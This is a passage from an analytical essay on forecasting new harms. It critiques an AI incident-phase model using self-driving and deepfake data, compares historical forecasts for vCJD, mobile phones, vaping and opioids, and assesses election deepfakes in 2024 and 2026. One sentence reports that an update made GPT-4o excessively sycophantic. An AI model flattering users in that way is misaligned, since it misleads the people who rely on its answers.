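Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the phases, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for 2019 to early 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for news stories to appear up to six months late raised the correlation only to 0.199, still too weak to rule out chance.

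They then assigned phases to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, or 13 out of 85, when chance alone would produce 9.7%, or about eight. (The dates given for the comparison cover only 74 months, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.) Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 46 of the months the database contained no incidents, while California had at least one collision every month, so those months could never agree. Leaving them out, the phases matched in a third of the remaining 39 months. That is better than 15.3%, but still useless for deciding when to intervene.

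Part of the disagreement comes from what each source includes. The incidents in the AI Incident Database come from several states and include Tesla's driver-assistance system, which California doesn't count as autonomous. The database was more clearly misleading about the company Cruise. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless service, and its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But average risk in the database rose slightly over the next six months because the story attracted so much coverage.

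Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, and they suggest that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. This may be true, but the fall wasn't statistically significant, since a trend at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the real rate were constant. With only 39 incidents, even a large improvement would be hard to detect. The mileage also covers only California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

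The phase labels depend heavily on where the researchers set the boundaries. The paper sets the boundary for high risk at 0.3 standard deviations above average, but its published results match those it reports for a boundary of 0.5. At 0.3, 30% of months would be in the "endemic, unmitigated" phase instead of 10%.

For a new harm, the missing "rare" phases are a bigger problem. Self-driving incidents averaged only 0.6 a month, so a single incident put a month above average. No month could qualify as "rare occurrence", the phase an official looking for early warnings would most want to identify.

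In February 2025 the model classified self-driving cars as being in rapid expansion, and a separate forecast predicted that recorded incidents would return to a normal level of about 0.8 a month over the following year. Official US records show that crashes nearly doubled in 2025, while mileage more than tripled, and the incident forecast did not predict either change.

### Did deepfakes really change in March 2022?

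For deepfakes, no official count exists to check the model against. Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake", the popularity of eight free software tools on GitHub, and an accelerating trend to estimate how many incidents to expect each month. They then ran PELT on the difference between expected and recorded incidents. It identified the March 2022 turning point mentioned earlier, after which average risk stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

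The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But neither tool can have caused it, because both came out in 2023. The paper's appendix even describes Roop as having triggered that year's viral explosion of deepfakes.

The timing of the break is also uncertain. From July 2020 to February 2022, risk was 0.83 standard deviations below average, much lower than in 2017–2020. More than half of the March 2022 jump was a return to the 2017–2020 level. With a lower penalty, PELT instead dates the jump to high risk to January 2023, the year the raw counts surged. When another check changed how quickly the tools' popularity faded, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021.

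The claim that the shift was permanent is no better supported. In the version of the model with the January 2023 jump, risk returns almost to average from February 2025, even though the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest rate. The model predicted nearly that many because the tools had become so popular. The researchers say it is unclear whether the danger fell or their measure of popularity grew faster than the incidents.

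Even choosing the label requires judgement. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes have been "endemic, mitigated" since March 2022, but Abraham and colleagues use "endemic, unmitigated" in their main results because they found no policy that had reduced the risk at a structural level. An official would respond very differently to these two labels.

If there was a shift in March 2022, an analyst would have needed months to notice it. The published averages imply that the database now has roughly nine deepfake incidents for March to December 2022, or 0.9 a month, compared with 0.3 a month before. After six months, the analyst might have seen five incidents instead of the two or so expected at the old rate. At that rate, there would be a 4% or so chance of seeing five or more in six months. That might have justified a closer look in the autumn of 2022, a few months before the surge, but only if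 editors had already added all five incidents.

The AI Incident Database has kept weekly copies since March 2021. Researchers could run the model on each copy, using only what was known at the time, to find out when the alarm would have gone off. They would also have to set the penalty in advance.

The paper's policy findings are based on few incidents too. It reports that deepfake risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, based on the three months before and after the change. At the time, the database recorded about one deepfake incident every three to five months, so one or two more or fewer could have changed the result.

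Abraham and colleagues used three standard methods to forecast deepfake incidents for the year from October 2025. The forecasts were 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. The researchers suggest the average, 9.3, as a central estimate for planning, but it doesn't show that the forecasts differ on whether incidents will fall or keep rising.

The lowest forecast had a range of 0 to 6 incidents a month. In Atherton's summer roundup, at least 11 entries from May 2026 describe faked images, video or audio of real people, well above that range. Six of the 11 come from the search for older Kosovo stories described earlier. Without them, the count would be five and the forecast would look accurate, so one editor's choice of what to search for can determine whether a forecast based on this database succeeds.

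### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that models alone are inadequate and that a panel of experts should decide which phase a harm has reached. They demonstrate this for self-driving cars, using incident reports but not official crash data. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so incidents should rise mainly when companies expand. From this, they identify three turning points, which are Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023.

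The last two come within six months of breaks in California's collision data (December 2021 and August 2023) that PELT did not find in the database. But PELT found breaks in both series in February 2021 and November 2024, so it isn't clear that reading the reports worked better. The demonstration also appears to rest on the reasoning of the researchers, who knew what had happened to Cruise and had already analysed the collision data they were supposed to do without. A fair test would give independent experts the database as it stood in, say, December 2021 and ask them what would happen next.

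The assumption that products never become more dangerous is also risky for other harms. It implies that forecasting harm only requires forecasting use, but products can get worse, as GPT-4o did when an OpenAI update made it excessively sycophantic.

A panel's judgement can also affect the data. In February 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Coverage like this can encourage people to report more incidents, which would seem to confirm the original judgement.

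Forecasting tournaments make expert judgement easier to check by asking for probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, on which lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a panel estimates the probability that each of 20 AI harms will double within two years. If five of them do, someone who had said 25% for every harm would score 0.1875. The panel has to score lower than that to show that it can tell which harms will grow, because someone who knows only that a quarter of harms tend to double can't tell an official which ones will.

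Experts have sometimes badly underestimated AI's capabilities. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't show that either group was poorly calibrated, but a panel that underestimates what AI can do may also miss harms that depend on new abilities.

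The institute began surveying a new panel of AI experts in 2025. The panel's median forecast was that 15% of adults would use AI every day for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from about 6%. This is a forecast of exposure, so to estimate harm, the panel would also need to forecast how many of those users will become dependent or unwell, and what share of them would have done so anyway.

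Prediction markets also combine judgements. People buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a collective estimate of its probability. Traders have a financial reason to correct a price they think is wrong. But if a contract depended on the number of entries in the AI Incident Database, they would also have a reason to influence that number. Anyone can submit an article, so a trader who had bet on a high total could search old local news for genuine incidents that editors had missed and submit them.

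A count from a public agency or a representative survey would be harder to influence. If only the incident database is available, the forecasting question should name the saved copy that will be used to settle it, because totals for past years keep changing. For voice-cloning scams, a panel could forecast both the number of 2027 incidents in the database's July 2028 copy and the share of adults who tell a survey that they lost money to such a scam in 2027. If the panel expects the database count to triple but the survey result to stay level, it is predicting that reporting will rise without an increase in victims.

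## How accurate were early forecasts of harm from other technologies?

Most forecasts of AI harm are too recent to check, but researchers have been forecasting the scale of other new harms for decades, with mixed results. Variant CJD killed far fewer people than early forecasts said it might, and brain tumours did not increase as some studies of mobile phones implied they would. Vaping injuries began to fall about a month after the first national warning, while opioid deaths rose for most of two decades.

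### Variant CJD

Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The British government announced a possible link between the two diseases in 1996. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002) estimated in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* that about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the food supply in Great Britain by then. Doctors had identified only 14 patients when researchers published the first forecast in January 1997. According to Leff in BioWorld Today, Simon Cousens, one of those researchers, told reporters that such a small number helped to rule out the most catastrophic scenarios but not a large epidemic.

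The epidemiologist Roy Anderson later estimated that between 63 and 136,000 people would die. He told Prospect magazine that his group had not known how infectious the beef was or how long people took to fall ill. "I think in a normal world we wouldn't have published," he said.

Back-calculation, which infers past infections from the cases seen so far, can't easily separate the number of people infected from the time the disease takes to develop. By the end of 2000, 84 people had died. If those were 40% of all the deaths the disease would ever cause, the final total would be 210. If the disease developed so slowly that they were only 0.1%, the total would be 84,000.

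The table shows the highest number of deaths that Anderson's group considered compatible with the data at each stage. The death counts come from *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), the official record of the UK's surveillance unit, NCJDRSU.

| Data up to the end of | Deaths so far | Upper limit of forecast | Further deaths by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 23 | Over 1 million | 155 |
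| 1999 | 56 | About 140,000 | 122 |
| 2000 | 84 | About 50,000 | 94 |
| 2001 | 104 | About 7,000 | 74 |
| 2002 | 121 | 540 | 57 |

The first two limits cover the whole epidemic, and the other three cover only future deaths. The UK total is now 178, and the last patient died in 2016.

The upper limit on projected vCJD deaths in the UK fell by a factor of more than 90 between the 2000 and 2002 data. In *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues attribute this entirely to the fall in annual deaths, from 28 to 20 to 17, and to the stable ages of the victims. An enormous epidemic would have required a very long incubation period, with deaths rising for years, so most of the scenarios with very high death tolls no longer fitted the data once deaths peaked early.

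The 2003 forecast was accurate in the short term. It predicted 40 deaths for 2003–2008, with a 95% range of 8 to 138, and 44 people died. It also predicted 40 deaths for the whole period to 2080. There have already been 57, which is more than predicted but well within the range of 9 to 540. The model did not cover about four of these deaths, three in people who caught the disease from blood transfusions and one in a person whose genetic type differed from that of all the earlier confirmed patients.

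A second signal made the long-term estimate worse. Researchers had tested 8,318 stored appendixes for the abnormal protein linked to the disease and found one positive sample. Adding this result raised the best estimate to 100 further deaths, with a range of 10 to 2,600. Later surveys found the protein in about one appendix in 2,000 to 4,000, which would mean 15,000 to 30,000 people in a population of 60 million. But Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, note that some positive samples date from before BSE appeared, and others came from people born after strict food controls began. A positive sample may therefore be a poor predictor of who will fall ill.

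D'Aignaux, Cousens and Smith (2001), in *Predictability of the UK variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease epidemic*, found that the data fitted anything from a few hundred to several million infections. But their model allowed for at most several thousand cases of disease, because if millions were infected, the average incubation period would have to exceed a human lifetime, and most of those people would die of something else first.

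More data did not always produce a better forecast. In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) predicted a long tail of cases that would peak at around 11 a year. According to Roberts and colleagues, the median forecast was 390 future cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000. Only seven people have died of the disease since 2010. Even the 65 further cases in Roberts and colleagues' pessimistic scenario would leave the total below that range. The 2010 model assumed that people with other genetic types would fall ill in larger numbers and that carriers without symptoms would spread the disease through blood. There were almost no cases from which to estimate either effect.

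The most accurate early forecast relied on stronger assumptions. In *Estimation of epidemic size and incubation time based on age characteristics*, Valleron, Boelle and colleagues (2001) assumed that all infections occurred between 1980 and 1989 and that susceptibility fell steadily after age 15. They predicted 205 cases in total, with an upper limit of 403. innovations-report's *BSE’s epidemic proportions* reports that another modeller was surprised they could be so certain. They estimated an average incubation period of 16.7 years, whereas Roberts and colleagues' model puts it at about 12, so the total may have been accurate partly because errors cancelled out.

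BSE was much easier to forecast in cattle than its human form was in people. Experiments had shown how long infected cattle took to develop the disease, and Anderson's group predicted the decline of the British cattle epidemic well. Using data from before 1999, they also correctly predicted that cases in Portugal would peak that year. They used the same general method for people, but nobody could do the equivalent experiment on humans.

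### Mobile phones and brain tumours

The number of people exposed to mobile phones was never in much doubt, but researchers disagreed about whether phones caused any harm. In 2008, *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* considered the consequences if phones increased brain tumours by 50% or more. A 50% increase would raise a person's lifetime risk from 4–8 in 1,000 to 6–12 in 1,000.

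The concern that mobile phones cause brain tumours came mostly from case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with and without tumours how much they used their phones. Patients looking for an explanation may remember more use than they had. The largest study, Interphone, found no overall increase but 40% more gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, among the heaviest users. Interphone's researchers thought bias probably explained that increase, according to *Bioelectromagnetics Research within an Australian Context*.

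National tumour rates can test such a result without relying on anyone's memory. If a share f of the population has used phones for long enough to be affected, and users have R times the normal risk, then

$$\frac{\text{predicted rate}}{\text{background rate}} = 1 + f(R - 1)$$

In 1998, a little under half of the people in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had a mobile subscription. If mobile phones raised the risk of brain tumours by 50% after ten years, the tumour rate in 2008 should have been about 23% above the background rate. Between 1979 and 2008, the recorded rate of glioma, a type of brain tumour, rose by 0.4% a year in men and 0.3% in women, according to figures quoted in *Increasing Rates of Brain Tumours in the Swedish National Inpatient Register*. The total rise was about 12% in men and 9% in women over 29 years, and hardly anyone had a mobile phone for much of that time.

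This comparison was inconclusive in 2008 because the delay might be longer. With a 15-year delay, the 2008 rate would reflect mobile phone use in 1993, when fewer than one person in ten had a subscription, so it would have risen by only about 4%. By 2001, there were about 80 subscriptions per 100 people, so the same assumptions predict a 40% increase by 2016. A later Nordic study with data to 2016 found almost no rise among men aged 40 to 59, who had taken up mobile phones early.

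In 2012, Mark Little and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute made a similar comparison with American data. If the risks reported by a group of Swedish researchers were right, the glioma rate in 2008 would have been at least 40% higher than the recorded rate. Little and colleagues could not exclude the smaller effect that Interphone had found among the heaviest users. If a tenth of the population had a 40% higher risk, the national rate would rise by only 4%, and better scans or changes in diagnosis could easily produce or hide a rise that small.

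Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give national brain tumour rates. Aydin, Feychting and colleagues (2012), in *Childhood brain tumours and use of mobile phones*, consider comparison with these rates essential, since phone use among children rose steeply while tumour rates stayed fairly stable. *Increasing Rates of Brain Tumours* argues that national statistics are weaker evidence than case-control studies because they contain no information about individual phone use. That limitation is a good reason not to use them to rule out a small risk, but a 50% increase across nearly the whole population would be hard to miss in them.

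*Authors' Comment on “Brain Tumours* discusses a rise in glioblastoma, an aggressive form of glioma, in England between 1995 and 2015, but doesn't attribute it to any cause. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use* (2026) considers whether phone radiation could make existing abnormal cells grow faster. If radiation only brought some diagnoses forward by a year or two, it would affect national rates much less than if it caused new tumours.

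The predicted large increase in brain cancer from mobile phones has not appeared. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization combined 63 studies and found no link between mobile phone use and brain cancer, including among people who had used the phones for ten years or more.

### Vaping lung injury

In July 2019, doctors at a children's hospital in Wisconsin told state health officials about several teenagers with severe lung damage who had all been vaping. The CDC knew of 94 possible cases in 14 states by 15 August, and more than 450 by 6 September.

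Early in the 2019 US outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping, cases were doubling about every ten days. An analyst who extended that curve would have predicted roughly 23,000 cases by the end of October. The CDC's count in the last days of October was 1,888. When the agency stopped collecting reports in February 2020, it had counted 2,807 cases that led to hospitalization or death, including 68 deaths.

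The early growth in cases was partly an increase in reporting. Once doctors heard about the outbreak, they began to recognise patients they would previously have diagnosed with pneumonia, including some who had fallen ill weeks earlier. The CDC also changed which cases it counted, and its published total fell to 380 on 12 September because it now included only confirmed and probable cases, not possible ones.

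Emergency visits peaked in September and then declined. The discovery of the cause doesn't seem to fully explain the decline, because the evidence from patients' lungs came later. New York officials announced in early September that they had found vitamin E acetate, an oily additive, in many cannabis vaping products used by patients, but the CDC did not report finding it in patients' lungs until November. In a larger study published that December, researchers found it in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people. By then, weekly hospital admissions had been falling for about three months. Public warnings probably persuaded some people to stop vaping, and some suppliers may have stopped using the additive after the New York announcement.

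The injury was unusually easy to detect. Healthy teenagers rarely develop severe lung failure, so a handful of cases in one hospital was enough to alarm doctors. Patients also fell ill soon enough after exposure for doctors to ask what they had recently inhaled.

An adoption curve for e-cigarettes would have poorly predicted the 2019 outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries. Most users vaped nicotine, but about 82% of the patients for whom the CDC had information had used products containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. The harm came from a contaminated subset of those products, and exposure to that subset could fall quickly even if the total number of people vaping did not.

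### Opioids

Clear signals of the opioid crisis appeared years before most officials treated it as a national emergency. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a strong slow-release painkiller, in 1996. Doctors wrote about 670,000 prescriptions for it for non-cancer pain in 1997 and 6.2 million in 2002. In early 2000, the chief federal prosecutor in Maine warned doctors across the state by letter that people were abusing the drug.

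US overdose deaths involving opioids also rose 48%, from 8,050 in 1999 to 11,920 in 2002, according to death certificates. But the CDC researcher Leonard Paulozzi and colleagues did not publish their analysis of the growth in painkiller deaths over those years until 2006.

An analyst using only the figures for 1999 and 2002 could have forecast later deaths by adding the same number each year or by applying the same percentage growth.

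| Year | Same number added each year | Same percentage growth | Recorded opioid deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 22,000 | 34,000 | 21,000 |
| 2017 | 31,000 | 85,000 | 48,000 |
| 2021 | 36,000 | 143,000 | 80,000 |

The straight-line forecast was almost exactly right for 2010 but far too low after that. The exponential forecast was too high throughout. Both predicted a very large problem within a decade, and either would have been a better basis for planning than assuming that deaths would stay near 12,000.

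A much later published forecast was less accurate. In 2014, Salima Darakjy and colleagues at Columbia University predicted that deaths from all drug overdoses would peak at about 50,000 a year around 2017 and fall to about 6,000 by 2035. Actual deaths were about 70,000 in 2017 and 108,000 in 2022. They had fallen to around 80,000 by 2024, still well above the predicted peak.

Darakjy and colleagues relied on Farr's law, a nineteenth-century observation that epidemics tend to rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical curve. Their data on deaths ended in 2011, so the curve they fitted could not account for illegal fentanyl, which began to spread widely around 2013. Fentanyl is far stronger than heroin and changed the risk each user faced. Farr's law had also greatly underestimated AIDS cases. In 1990, researchers used it to predict about 200,000 US cases in total, but doctors had reported more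 than 500,000 by the end of 1995.

The early underestimate of opioid addiction also came from using a harm rate measured in the wrong patients. A five-sentence letter published in 1980 reported only four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients who had received opioids in hospital, but people with chronic pain might take the drugs at home for years. A 2017 analysis found 608 later publications that cited the letter, and 72% of them used it as evidence that addiction was rare. An analyst who multiplied the letter's rate by the growing number of prescriptions would have predicted very little addiction, even with an accurate forecast of prescribing.

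### How often do early warnings turn out to be false?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false alarms. These four cases can show how forecasts fail but not how often. They were a US swine flu vaccination programme in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

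The swine flu programme began after 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain and one died. Officials feared a pandemic partly because major flu epidemics seemed to arrive every 11 years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and because no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. Both patterns came from very few events. The government planned to vaccinate about 200 million people and reached 40 million, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of spread.

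Hansen and Tickner count a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, cases where critics had overlooked part of the risk, or cases where reducing one risk created another.

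The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, argued in a piece published by Cambridge Network that this definition excludes most false alarms, including the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner call this an "unregulated alarm" because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. That distinction is reasonable for judging regulators, but the claim still counts as a false alarm when judging forecasts. Large studies found no link, and the claim did harm by discouraging parents from vaccinating their children.

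The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If a third of the 88 cases were real and a third undecided, about 30 remain, including the four accepted false alarms. Leaving out the undecided cases, the rate is about 7% (4 of about 59) if only those four count as false alarms, and about 50% if all 30 do. The true rate by a forecaster's standard is probably between the two, because some of the 30 did involve a real danger.

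Neither percentage applies to early warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few publications by people who believed society overreacts to risks. The agency's first volume, published in 2001, had the opposite bias, since it contained only harms that officials missed. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but counting examples from these two collections can't establish that.

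BSE shows why a simple tally of missed warnings and false alarms is misleading. The 2001 volume includes it as a missed warning, because British officials spent years reassuring the public that beef was probably safe. Forecasts in the late 1990s then allowed for a far larger epidemic than the one that followed. The harm was first underestimated and then overestimated, but a tally would record only one of these errors.

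### Recurring panics about new media

Research on new media offers many more apparent false alarms. The psychologist Amy Orben described the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941, for example, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and the US Senate held hearings. Decades later, the researcher Carol Tilley examined Wertham's files and found that he had altered and combined some of his patients' accounts.

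Orben argues that the same cycle repeats with each new technology. Public concern grows, politicians ask scientists for answers, and researchers begin almost from scratch, with new measures and little theory carried over from the previous technology. By the time they have good evidence, attention has moved to something newer. Television replaced radio as the main worry before researchers had established how radio affected children, and video games and social media later followed the same pattern.

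The pattern is a good reason to distrust early claims that a new medium is harming most of its users, but it is weaker evidence that such claims are always wrong. If researchers abandon a question before answering it, the fear remains untested, and calling it a panic assumes it was wrong. Historians also tend to choose examples that look foolish now. Early worries that proved correct, such as those about cigarettes, usually appear in histories of public health instead.

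### Why remembered cases are a biased sample

People remember a few famous scares and the warnings that came before disasters, but forget most other warnings. If researchers issue 1,000 early warnings and 50 of the suspected harms become widespread, the true success rate is 5%.

| Who compiles the list | Real harms included | False alarms included | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's warnings | 50 | 950 | 5% |
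| An author writing about ignored warnings | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| An author writing about foolish scares | 2 | 190 | 1% |

Both authors could describe every case on their lists accurately and still badly mislead readers about how much to trust the next warning. None of these lists includes harms that nobody predicted, so even the complete list of 1,000 warnings can't show how many harms forecasters missed.

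A fair scorecard would collect warnings as they are issued, under a fixed rule, and keep them all. Drug regulation comes close to this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly publishes lists of possible side effects found in reports from patients and doctors. Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues traced 603 of these signals from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved about two-thirds of them, and roughly 78% of those resolved led to regulatory action, usually a change to the drug's label. That is far above the 5% in the invented example, partly because the FDA screens reports before it lists a signal. A label change also doesn't prove that the drug caused the side effect, so the scorecard would need a separate measure of harm.

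Each warning would also need a number, a date and a definition of the harm. The 2003 forecast for variant CJD can now be checked because it had all three, unlike a warning that comic books corrupt children. Undecided cases should stay on the list too, because dropping them would bias it towards harms that appear quickly. An analyst checking mobile phones in 2008 could have ruled out a large effect that appeared within ten years, but not one that took longer.

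The score should also penalise forecasts that are too wide to be useful. All the published ranges for variant CJD from 1997 to 2003 contained the eventual number of deaths, so counting only hits would rate them equally. Under the interval score described earlier, a range of 63 to 136,000 scores about 136,000, while the later range of 9 to 540 scores 531, which is far better. But the later forecast had three more years of data, so a fair comparison would include only forecasts made at about the same time.

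Preventive action is the hardest thing to allow for, because a forecast can prompt people to take the action that makes it wrong. If the CDC had predicted 23,000 vaping injuries by the end of October 2019, the low final count could have meant that the forecast was poor or that people had heeded it. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by publishing two forecasts, one assuming that nobody acts and one assuming that a particular measure takes effect. If only some states or countries adopt the measure, researchers can compare each group with the matching forecast.

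## How have forecasts of AI harm turned out so far?

Forecasts about AI are much more recent than those about mad cow disease, but four are old enough to compare with later evidence. Deepfakes did not visibly swing the 2024 elections, but AI-made sexual images became common enough to show up in surveys of teenagers. Fraud losses have risen almost as fast as the consulting firm Deloitte predicted, though AI's share of them is unknown. It is too early to judge the forecasts about entry-level jobs.

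### Election deepfakes in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and warned that AI was amplifying it. The ranking came from a survey in which about 1,500 experts rated a list of risks. Such a ranking is hard to score because it contains no probability and no event that would prove it wrong. A testable version would have been "There is a 20% chance that a deepfake will change the winner of a national election by the end of 2024".

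The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that nothing of the kind would happen, though they gave no probability either. They argued in 2023 that AI makes false content cheaper to create but not to distribute, and that distribution is the difficult part of an influence campaign.

After most of the year's elections, Kapoor and Narayanan checked this against 78 uses of AI that WIRED had collected from around the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that 39 of the 78 involved no intent to deceive. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a cloned voice to read out typed messages. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. For each deceptive case, they estimated what the same content would have cost without AI, using actors or photo editors,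 and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

Other collections from 2024 were also small.

| Who counted | What they looked for | AI items found |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED | AI in elections worldwide, 2024 | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Election deepfakes worldwide, from September 2023 | 133 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI content in European elections | 27 |
| News Literacy Project | All kinds of falsehood about the US presidential election | About 60 of 1,000 |

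The last row comes from Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good*, which gives AI's share as 6%. The same project found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down speech or misleading cuts, seven times as often as AI content.

These lists leave out any fake that nobody noticed. Even if the News Literacy Project overlooked four out of every five AI fakes and no other falsehoods, AI items would still be a minority, at 300 of about 1,240 falsehoods (24%). The lists can also overcount AI fakes. WIRED's collection included a video made with a hired actor and no AI.

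### Did the fakes change any votes?

People had forecast that fakes would change votes, but the number of fakes measures only exposure. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence of an effect on votes, because most of the people who saw the content already agreed with it. This finding would be stronger if someone had compared voters who saw a fake with similar voters who didn't.

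Experiments with ordinary campaign ads offer a rough guide to how much a deepfake could affect an election. The political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck pooled 59 experiments from the 2016 US campaign and found that, on average, watching an ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point. If a deepfake were equally persuasive and reached a tenth of voters, it would shift the overall result by less than 0.1 points, which matters only in a nearly tied election. The results came out in 2020, so a forecaster could have made this calculation in 2023.

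The most famous fake of 2024 was a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. It took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The consultant behind it was fined $6 million. Two false stories, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, dominated the last weeks of the campaign, but AI played little part in them.

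Fakes released in the last days of a campaign are the hardest to dismiss, because there is little time to correct them. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared of a liberal party's leader seeming to discuss rigging the vote. The party lost, and some commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake, though nobody had measured the recording's effect. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote. Neither result shows how people would have voted without the fake.

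Some forecasters changed their minds. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy*, Michael Osborne of Oxford University criticised "AI minimizers" in late 2023 but later compared AI's effect on misinformation to adding a snowball to the ocean.

### The 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its later counts rose quickly, so anyone who concluded from 2024 that campaigns had little use for AI would have badly underestimated how much they would use it in the next election.

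| Counted up to | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |

The first two rows are from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the third is from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives a figure for the whole campaign that is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

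The Wesleyan Media Project finds these ads through press reports, disclaimers and its staff's own viewing, and calls its total an undercount. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 69% of the ads identified by September had none. A realistic ad without a disclaimer could easily escape notice. The rise between May and October is also weak evidence about AI use by itself, because campaigns buy more ads of every kind as an election approaches. Even $187 million is under 2% of the $10.8 billion the tracking firm AdImpact projected for all political advertising in the 2025–26 cycle.

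Republicans and their allies accounted for 88% of the AI spending up to October. Many of the ads attacked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. One showed a fabricated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, and many people drew the conclusion in the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

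That conclusion is plausible, but the results aren't enough to establish it. One party bought nearly all the ads and then lost heavily across the country for many reasons, so AI ads would look useless even if each had won over a few voters. Talarico also made the ads a campaign issue, and one of his own ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). The effect of the attack ads includes whatever backlash they caused. A campaign could measure this net effect by showing an ad in a random half of similar districts, but campaigns rarely publish such tests.

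Votes may also be the wrong outcome to watch. The law professor Nathaniel Persily argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main danger is politicians dismissing real footage as fake. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the scandal was reported in text, but generally not when there was video. If people come to trust video less, these false claims could work against video too.

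The small effect of ordinary ads and Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution were the early signals that supported the correct forecast. Both apply to content that people watch. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, conversations with chatbots changed voters' attitudes to candidates more than typical ads do, so a forecast about chatbots and elections would need a different baseline.

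### Sexual images

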